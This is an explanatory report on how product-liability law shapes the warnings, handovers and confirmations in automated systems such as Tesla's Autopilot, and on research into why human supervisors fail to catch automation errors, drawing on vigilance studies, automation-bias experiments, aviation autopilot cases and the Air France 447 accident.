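# How Legal Liability Shapes Human-Automation Interfaces and Contributes to Failures of Human Oversight

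## What is the link between a manufacturer's legal exposure and an operator's interface?

Many automated systems do most of a job and leave a person, the operator, to catch their mistakes. For example, a car steers itself while its driver watches the road, or a hospital program checks prescriptions that a doctor still has to sign. The interface is everything the operator and system use to inform and control each other, including displays, alarms, controls, confirmations and handovers. An oversight failure occurs when the operator does not catch or correct an error in time.

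A manufacturer's legal exposure is the losses it expects from lawsuits, prosecutions and regulatory action over a product. The interface affects this exposure because people injured in an accident may sue the manufacturer, and lawyers on both sides will then go through every message it put on the screen. This gives the manufacturer a reason to care about the wording of a warning or the timing of a handover, apart from whether the operator can make use of it.

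Each time the driver of a 2018 Tesla Model 3 switched on Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, the dashboard showed a message to keep hands on the wheel and "be prepared to take over at any time" (quoted in *Tesla, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, 2025). The message may correct a driver who thinks the car needs no help, but it appears when the driver switches the feature on, and the danger may come ten seconds or an hour later. The message had more effect in court. Jeremy Banner died when his Model 3, with Autosteer on, drove under a trailer, and the judges refused to let his estate seek punitive damages from Tesla, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse.

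When a doctor orders two drugs that can interact, for example, a prescribing screen may show a warning that the doctor must click away before the order goes through. The warning can prevent a dangerous combination if the doctor reads it, but a doctor who sees dozens of them a day may not. The click also creates a record that the software displayed a warning and the doctor went ahead, which is valuable to the manufacturer even if nobody read the warning.

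### What an injured person has to prove

Most lawsuits over car crashes allege negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, and most are against drivers. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, cites a count of 5,000 to 12,000 negligence claims against American drivers resolved each year since 2000, compared with 50 to 200 product cases a year against carmakers. Robertson expects the proportions to shift as software takes over more of the driving.

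Claims against a manufacturer usually fall under strict product liability. The injured person must show that a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own specifications, such as a badly tightened bolt or, in software, a speed limit typed as 255 instead of 25. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit has it. A failure to warn means that the instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger were inadequate and better ones could have reduced the harm.

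Strict liability is less strict for design and warning defects than its name suggests. American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law published and revised by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its third version kept strict liability for manufacturing defects but requires only that designs and warnings be "reasonably safe", according to Jotwell, a website where law professors review scholarship. An interface is nearly always a matter of design and warnings, so disputes about interfaces depend on what was reasonable.

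Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the older consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The risk-utility test, which most states use, weighs the harm a design causes against the cost of avoiding it. The third Restatement ties this test to a reasonable alternative design, so the injured person points to a safer version that the maker could have built and argues that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. For a car that needs supervision, the alternative might be a camera that checks where the driver is looking, or software that can't be started on the wrong kind of road. States differ on who must prove their case about the design. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that it was not defective, while in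 South Carolina the plaintiff must identify the flaw and the better design.

Robertson quotes an industry observer's example in which 90 percent of drivers supervise a system well and crash half as often as before, while 10 percent supervise it badly and crash twice as often. Crashes fall to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 of the old number. Robertson thinks a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a system significantly safer overall than an ordinary car. But the alternative-design test compares the system with a better version of itself, and the crashes that end up in court are those of the careless 10 percent. If closer monitoring merely returned these drivers to their old crash rate, total crashes would fall further, to 0.55 of the old number.

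Makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse. A driver who dozes off while the car steers has disobeyed the instructions, but a maker can predict that some drivers will doze off. What happens when the maker predicted this misuse and printed a warning against it?

The two most recent Restatements of Torts conflict on whether a warning can make up for an unsafe design. Under comment j of the second, from 1965, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. Under comment l of the third, from 1998, a manufacturer must design out a risk when it can reasonably do so. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether warnings can cure dangerous designs, contrasts comment j with the newer comment's statement that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". One reason given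 in comment l is that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow what they read, which applies closely to people who supervise machines.

FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* presents two cases as evidence that a company cannot rely on warnings alone. In one, from Texas, a man saw a prominent warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of a person thrown into the air, and mounted it anyway. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design.

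Warnings still matter a good deal. *In Compliance Magazine* quotes a standard textbook view that ignoring a warning should ordinarily bar recovery if the danger is evident, the disobedience was a substantial cause of the harm and the maker could not easily have designed the danger out. *Driving Uncertainty*, an MTLR post by a student editor, goes further and suggests that explicit warnings in an owner's manual may seem to foreclose a claim that a driver-assistance system is defective, but it concedes that courts have not settled whether a manual is enough. It cites two cases in which the manual's text did not reach the person it was written for. A 1987 decision held that a better warning would have been futile because the user never opened the manual, and a 2007 decision held that Ford owed no warning beyond the manual's.

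If the maker is liable, most states divide responsibility by comparative fault. Suppose a jury values an injured driver's losses at $1 million and puts 60 percent of the fault on the driver. The driver would collect $400,000 in some states and nothing in others, which bar recovery by anyone more at fault than the defendant. A few states, including Nebraska and Montana, do not reduce strict-liability awards for ordinary carelessness by the user. Wherever the reduction applies, shifting blame to the operator saves the maker money, and the easiest way to shift it is to show that the operator neglected a clearly stated duty.

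Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish extreme wrongdoing and deter others. Florida requires negligence as grave as criminal manslaughter, so Banner's estate could not claim them. Juries can still award very large sums. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami case over another Autopilot crash, jurors put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla and awarded $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The $200 million punitive part was on appeal in July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation argued for striking it down in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026).

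### Who has to watch the road

For cars, SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021) describes the operator's duty. It sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). Disputes about supervision mostly concern the middle levels. Each feature at these levels works only within its operational design domain, the conditions, such as road type and weather, for which the maker designed it.

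| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver, continuously | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | The person in the driver's seat, on request or after an evident failure |
| 4 | System | System | System, for example by parking at the roadside |

At SAE Level 2, the person behind the wheel is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. At Level 3, they may stop watching the road but must stay ready to respond to an alert called a request to intervene. At Level 4, they are a passenger until the feature is switched off.

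SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal". In an article that Robertson discusses, the legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman disagree, because they think a scheme based on who supervises is really about law. They infer that the industry likes the label "Level 2 plus" for its most capable driver-assistance systems because a higher level would bring in regulators and Level 2 leaves the driver responsible for crashes. They would classify a car by what its software does. If the software steers through turns at intersections, they would class the car as highly automated, whatever the driver is told to do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does this on city streets, but Tesla classes it as Level 2.

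### Four design responses to legal exposure

A manufacturer's cheapest response to legal exposure is to instruct the operator to supervise. Tesla tells drivers in its online manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, "You are driving Model S at all times." It also makes drivers responsible for deciding whether the car should stop or continue at an intersection, and warns them never to predict which the software will do. Drivers therefore have to notice a wrong decision as it happens, without a firm expectation to compare it with. Some drivers are poorly equipped to do this. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tesla has promoted the system with a video of a 93-year-old owner while requiring every driver to monitor the road. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer interviewed for the article, pointed out that the slow reactions, poor sight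 or failing memory that make such a car attractive also make its owner a poor backup for it.

Manufacturers can also add warnings. Banner's manual warned that the adaptive cruise control could miss objects, especially above 50 miles per hour, misjudge the distance to the car ahead, and cancel itself unexpectedly at any time. These warnings are useful, but they cover almost every way the feature could fail, so after nearly any crash Tesla could point to a warning that covered it. They help drivers less, because drivers can't tell from them which failure will happen or when.

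A third response is to narrow the stated conditions of use, or to hand control back to the operator where those conditions end. Tesla's agreement described Autosteer as designed for highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic. Banner was still able to switch it on where a truck could turn across his path. The trial judge who first allowed the punitive claim objected that Tesla had not confined the feature to suitable roads. Robertson, citing a Consumer Reports comparison, notes that other makers enforce such limits in software. The first Level 3 system for American buyers, which Mercedes announced in early 2023, was to work only on Nevada freeways, at up to 40 miles per hour and in good weather and light. A software limit keeps the operator out of conditions the system cannot handle. If the limit exists only in the agreement, the operator can still drive into those conditions, and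 the agreement is then evidence that the operator broke the rules.

When Autopilot cannot steer, a Tesla sounds a chime and displays "Take over immediately". This message transfers responsibility to the driver at once, before they have had time to understand the situation. Robertson cites estimates that people need at least two to three seconds just to recognise that a warning calls for action. At 69 miles per hour, the speed Banner had set, a car covers 200 to 300 feet in that time.

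Finally, a maker can record the operator's confirmation. Before first using Autosteer, Banner had to accept an agreement to pay attention and keep his hands on the wheel. To enable the newer system, a driver reads a popup window and touches "Yes". If the driver ignores so many warnings that the system shuts itself off, Tesla counts the trip as a "strikeout", and it suspends the feature for a week after five strikeouts. Robertson quotes scholars who suggest that makers may want detailed recordings of the cabin during handovers so they can later pursue drivers for negligence.

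Hardware that helps a manufacturer defend itself in court can also help the operator, so nobody can infer a company's motive from the design alone. A cabin camera could incriminate a driver, but it is also the best way to notice that the driver has looked away. Earlier Teslas relied on force at the steering wheel instead, and one company sold a small weight, the "Autopilot Buddy", that fooled the sensor. In 2018 the federal road safety regulator ordered the seller to stop.

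### From exposure to oversight failure

The central claim is a chain of cause and effect:

legal exposure → design choice → operator's task → oversight failure

A company that expects lawsuits chooses an interface that will help its defence, the interface gives the operator a job that people do badly, and the operator then misses the automation's error. Each step in this chain needs its own evidence.

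The effect of legal exposure on design is the hardest link to establish, because it concerns motives. Good evidence would be company documents, testimony from engineers, or designs that changed when the law did. Much of what critics offer is weaker. Widen and Koopman say openly that they are inferring a motive. A 2016 Tesla video is also weak evidence of motive. It was an advertisement, and its claim that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" was false. Robertson reports that the video was staged and that drivers had to take control several times during filming.

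Motives other than limiting liability can produce the same interface. A steering-wheel sensor may cost less than a camera, and customers may prefer fewer alerts. According to Osmonbekov, Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the product's name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, so that change came more from regulatory pressure than from the threat of jury verdicts.

Legal exposure can also improve design. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, written for people who build vehicles, advises them to include product-liability questions in their formal reviews of how a design might fail, starting with which alternative designs could perform the same function. This advice applies comment l to engineering practice. Whether a company follows it or writes another warning depends a good deal on which it expects a court to reward.

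The link from design to task is easier to check, since anyone can compare what an interface requires of the operator with the time and information it provides. Evidence for the link from task to failure has to come from experiments and accident investigations. People monitor reliable machines poorly, but a driver who was looking at a phone when the car went wrong might have been looking at it in an ordinary car too. Only a comparison with manual driving can show how much the job of supervising added to the distraction.

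## Why do people fail when they are asked only to watch and intervene?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, gives the classic account of why people supervise machines badly. The main irony is that a more advanced control system may depend more heavily on the person supervising it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to replace them. They automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with whatever remains, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The remaining tasks are generally to check that the automation is working and to take over when it isn't. Because operators no longer do the easy work, they lose the practice it gave them for the hard cases.

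Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced plant operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while beginners overshoot in both directions. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over just when something has gone wrong and the usual actions won't work, as the crew of Air France Flight 447 did in 2009. Bainbridge argued that operators lose skill this way but did not test it. The studies behind the argument compared experts with beginners and did not follow the same operators before and after automation.

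Knowledge also fades without frequent use, and people learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

The operator must also know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds does not have that time and must decide with very little information.

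Monitoring an automated system is difficult for different reasons than taking over from it. Companies install computers to make certain decisions faster than a person can, using more variables. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a controller keeps refilling a leaking tank, the level looks normal until the tank leaks faster than the pump can fill it.

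Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators had a dull job with heavy responsibility and no chance to practise for it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields three decades later, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

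### Watching for a rare event

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In Mackworth's clock test, subjects watched a pointer move around a blank dial one step per second and reported whenever it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, 2022). Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20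 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Bainbridge drew the stronger conclusion from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. That suggests a larger drop than 10 percent. The decline also depends on the task. In some experiments with 6 to 36 places to watch, subjects showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. Mackworth's curve may therefore not apply unchanged to a driver on a motorway.

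Mackworth also tried some remedies. A half-hour break restored performance completely, but telling subjects to be on high alert during a supposed danger period had no effect. In another version, subjects waited an hour for a telephone message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when it came. A warning that a driver accepts before setting off is more like the instruction to be on high alert than the phone call.

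People can miss a signal because they can't distinguish it from the background, or because they have become less willing to report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. In many of the studies in the National Academies chapter, detections declined because subjects began to demand more evidence before responding. They may have done so because they had learned how rare the signals were.

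This caution is partly rational. If signals make up a fraction *p* of events and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to respond only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely with a signal as without one. In the clock test *p* is 0.01, so the threshold is 99. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 events, it is 9,999. Drivers should set a far lower threshold, since hitting a truck is much worse than braking needlessly, but the best threshold still rises as faults become rarer.

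### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Most operators have other work to do while they monitor. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people in a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some subjects, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for the others.

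After about 20 minutes, subjects whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than subjects whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well and reliability made no difference. This suggests that subjects with other tasks had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it, and that boredom was not the main problem. The experiment compared constant with variable reliability, so it does not by itself show that people are worse at supervising a better machine.

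Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, without adequate checking. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the system despite evidence against it. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, measured both kinds of error in 80 students doing a simplified flying task. The students tracked a target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone.

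Half of the students had an aid that signaled when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

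On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They relied on it anyway, so correcting people's beliefs about a machine's reliability may not be enough to make them check it.

The aid still improved the total score, from 83.68 to 88.67 correct responses out of 100. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events where it worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. So the aid was worth having if every event mattered equally, but it would have done net harm if the events it got wrong mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the others, which is easy to imagine in an aircraft.

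The subjects were students pressing buttons for course credit, but experts have the same weakness. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If so, a manufacturer can't fix the problem by giving drivers firmer instructions.

Someone who knows the instructions well can still turn to other tasks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 2016 email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had been absorbed in emails and calls while testing Autopilot: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a literature review that found the same tendency in simulators and on real roads, and attributed it to monotony, boredom and the passive nature of supervising.

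### Taking back control

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working out the problem. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept over the task.

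Operators can also lose track of what the automation is doing. An autopilot may have several modes, and the same number can mean different things in different modes. Endsley's slides on automation list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case of mode confusion. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, that angle requires a descent of roughly 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended. This explanation is an inference from one accident, which is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

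Drivers often have very little time to intervene. The table below shows a car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) towards a stationary truck 200 metres ahead. It assumes that the automation does not slow the car and that the driver, once in control, brakes hard on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared. The car then needs 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres to stop after braking begins.

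| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Total distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 metres | 124 metres | Stops 76 metres short |
| 5 seconds | 150 metres | 214 metres | Hits the truck at about 14 metres per second |
| 10 seconds | 300 metres | 364 metres | Hits the truck at full speed |

Recognising the warning, at Robertson's two to three seconds, would use up all the time in the first row.

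An average takeover time can hide the dangerous cases. Suppose nine drivers in ten take over in 2 seconds and the tenth takes 10 seconds. The average is 2.8 seconds, which leaves plenty of room to stop, but the tenth driver hits the truck at full speed. To judge whether a handover is safe, a designer needs to look at the slowest drivers.

Takeover times from everyday driving also need careful interpretation because drivers often choose when to take over. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) describes a field study in which Gershon and colleagues found that drivers frequently switched between levels of automation themselves, often because the system did not behave as they expected or liked, and not because of any immediate danger. Drivers who choose the moment are probably already watching the road, so these takeovers reveal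 little about how someone would respond to a surprise.

A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds may still not know whether the next lane is free, how close the car behind is, or what the system failed to detect. Swerving at that point could cause a different crash. Drivers don't need the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves, because a road is easier to take in than a chemical plant, but they may still take their first action after only a glance at the road.

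The table also assumes that the driver knows at once that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a handover, where a person takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, where the person must spot the bad behaviour and decide whether to override it. If a car steers towards a truck without sounding an alarm, the time the driver takes to notice adds to the takeover time. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm that they cannot prevent.

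### Why better automation can get worse supervision

As a machine improves, its operator sees fewer failures, gets less practice at handling them and has more reason to focus on something else. The vigilance experiments directly support part of this, since people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

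More reliable automation can improve total safety even when it makes operators worse at catching failures. The rate of uncaught failures is the automation's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the operator misses. If a system fails once every 100 hours and its operator misses 10 percent of the failures, one gets through every 1,000 hours. If engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, but the operator grows complacent and misses 50 percent, one gets through every 2,000 hours, half as often as before.

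In this example, complacency could not make the safer system worse than the old one, because even an operator who missed every failure would let through only one per 1,000 hours. But if the operator originally missed only 1 percent of failures, the old system let one through every 10,000 hours, and a rise in the miss rate to 50 percent would make the improved system five times as dangerous as the old one. So the effect of better automation depends on how well the operator caught failures before.

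More checking can also do harm. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance worsened overall performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. When a system is much better than its operator, some of the operator's interventions will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Laboratory experiments may make human supervision look better than it is, because they pack many failures into a short time. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events in a little over an hour, whereas a car owner might go months without seeing a serious error. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated car was set up not to avoid some road users. It acknowledges that so short a test could not capture how drivers adapt over days of use. Over that time, people might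 learn a system's weak points, or they might stop watching.

### Does holding people responsible make them check more?

A manufacturer that names the operator as the responsible party may hope that the threat of blame will keep the operator alert. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Automation Bias*. Pilots of aircraft with computerised displays flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The experimenters varied how accountable they held the pilots for their performance, but this made no significant difference.

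Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But the experimenters found this in a later analysis, and they had not assigned any pilots to feel accountable. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable, in which case a company or a court could not produce the same care by assigning responsibility.

Other experiments were more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as further evidence that accountability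 can improve performance, but doubts whether older findings apply to current technology.

One possible reason for the difference is that students in a laboratory have little at stake until someone holds them accountable, while pilots are already accountable for their flying every working day. Drivers are more like the pilots because they already risk dying in a crash, so the prospect of a lawsuit may give them little extra reason to stay alert.

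What people are held accountable for may also matter. Many researchers on judgement prefer to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision rather than for the result, because they worry that accountability for results adds stress and makes thinking less careful. Courts do examine how a driver behaved, but usually only after a crash, so a driver who looks at a phone during a hundred uneventful trips gets no correction from the law.

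Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. After an accident, an operator may therefore sincerely describe a warning or reading that the display never showed.

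## How did pilots and plant operators come to be blamed for failures of automated systems?

An operator who misses a machine's error is often the last person who could have prevented the accident, which makes them easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined accidents in which the blame seemed out of proportion to the operator's control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash and absorbing the force. A moral crumple zone is an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation for working properly. Elish allows that this can happen unintentionally, so the term does not imply that the manufacturer planned it.

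### Three Mile Island and the Therac-25

One of her two main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor, which then shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure but jammed open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge of how much cooling water was left, so the operators had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full, while alarms went off. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

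Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, although it also described the problems as systemic and recommended more attention to human factors in design. The Associated Press story ran under a headline about human error, but it described a bad interface when it reported that the operators had made the accident far more serious "because they could not tell what was happening in the reactor".

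Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But she objects that most coverage gave much less attention to the people who had designed a control room without the gauge, or to the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks while a pipe repeatedly clogged.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician rapidly typed an incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error as if it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Patients' lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake".

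Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the software. The technicians also had no way of knowing anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. The second reason seems to matter more. In her other main example, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the news report she quotes still concentrated on the pilots, even though it dates from 2012, after a full investigation.

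Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their news coverage, which can show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. She also limits herself to public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and says that an analysis of legal liability is beyond the article's scope. She does expect perceptions to affect the law indirectly. For example, people who believe an accident was their own fault may never learn whether they could have sued. But courts hear evidence that doesn't appear in newspapers, and they may assign responsibility differently.

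### Autopilots in court

Aviation has the longest record of such cases. In 1947, an American military aircraft flew from Newfoundland to England controlled by a programme on punched cards, while most of the crew had little to do. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that as autopilots took over more of the flying, responsibility under American law mostly stayed with pilots and airlines rather than moving to the companies that designed the autopilots.

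In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aeroplane crashed after trying to land in the turbulence behind an airliner. The claimants blamed air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. Another court similarly blamed a pilot who flew into cloud without using the autopilot. Both courts faulted the pilots for not using automation, so the cases are weak evidence that courts blamed pilots for failures of automation.

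In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), a passenger aircraft had flown into a mountain, and the claimants argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without realising it because the switch had no cover. The autopilot's manufacturer, Bendix, had warned in its manual that someone could operate the switch by accident. The judge held that the design did include a kind of guard, since "it gave warning of the occurrence of such negligence". A cover might have prevented the mistake, but a warning left it to the crew to avoid or notice it. The third Restatement of Torts later took the opposite position on such warnings.

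Claimants did better when the autopilot had clearly malfunctioned. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a faulty autopilot threw an airliner into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, one day after mechanics had replaced one of its parts. The jury sided with the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict because the airline had not proved that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, a jury found against the aircraft's manufacturer after hearing evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned just when the pilot needed to disengage it, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

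Such evidence is rare because a crash usually destroys it, and electronic parts have made it harder to prove when and how something failed. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that claimants almost never win against autopilot manufacturers, which fight every case and occasionally settle without admitting fault. This is only the lawyers' impression, and settlements leave no judgment to study. Still, their account suggests that lack of proof protects manufacturers at least as much as any belief that pilots are to blame.

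When a pilot is blamed, the airline, as the employer, usually pays instead. The pilot may lose a career or a reputation, but the main financial effect is to move the loss from the company that designed the interface to the airline that bought it.

### The pilot in command

American regulations assign responsibility for a flight in advance. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Elish and Hwang report that courts have consistently upheld this rule. The pilot is responsible for using the autopilot, not using it, using it incorrectly and even acting on its faulty information, unless a claimant can prove that the manufacturer was negligent or its product defective.

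The rule is useful because someone in the cockpit must be able to decide without arguing about who is entitled to. It pairs responsibility with authority. This becomes a problem when the pilot formally has the authority but lacks the information or time to exercise it.

Regulators also decide how much time a pilot gets to correct an autopilot malfunction. An autopilot must allow the pilot to disengage it quickly or to overpower it. Federal guidance from 2011 adds that the aircraft must stay safe if the pilot takes three seconds to correct a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, or one second while manoeuvring or approaching to land. These times are measured from when the pilot recognises the malfunction, so they exclude the time taken to notice it. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures.

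In her later article, Elish argues that the way regulators certify autopilots makes pilot error the default explanation. They certify the autopilot as a closed system, one that works under stated conditions and hands back control outside them. An autopilot that disconnects when its sensors fail has therefore worked correctly. If the pilot then misunderstands what is happening, the failure lies in the interaction between pilot and machine, which nobody has certified. Because the autopilot has not officially malfunctioned, the failure is put down to the pilot.

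She calls the arrangement partly a "liability shield". That would fit the idea that legal exposure shaped the design, but her case histories contain no evidence of why regulators or manufacturers adopted it. Also, the guidance she cites is for small aeroplanes, and airliners such as the Air France one come under different rules.

Accident investigators have often blamed pilots too. In 1934, both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff, and the regulator named the pilot's failure to use the right fuel tank as the probable cause. But the fuel gauge had not worked properly, and nobody had determined the aircraft's fuel consumption before putting it into service. Pilot or crew error was still the most common official cause of American airline accidents between 1978 and 1990.

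That statistic may be fair to pilots. Suppose an airline industry has 60 accidents from mechanical failure and 40 from crew error, and better engineering cuts these to 10 and 30. Crew error's share of accidents rises from 40 to 75 percent, even though crews cause fewer accidents. To find out whether "crew error" hides a design problem, an investigator has to look at what the crew could see and hear.

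### Air France Flight 447

French investigators had enough data to do this for Flight 447 because search teams recovered the recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The account below follows the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation bureau.

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2 a.m. universal time, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot at the controls had flown 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the other had flown 4,479. At 2:10:05, while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the external tubes used to measure airspeed. The airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

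The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". These control laws are the rules the computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. Normal law prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, but the alternate law that now applied did not. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and a pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

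The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. His colleague said that they had lost the airspeed readings, read out messages from the screen that lists faults, and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand airspeed display became correct again after 29 seconds, by which time the aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots.

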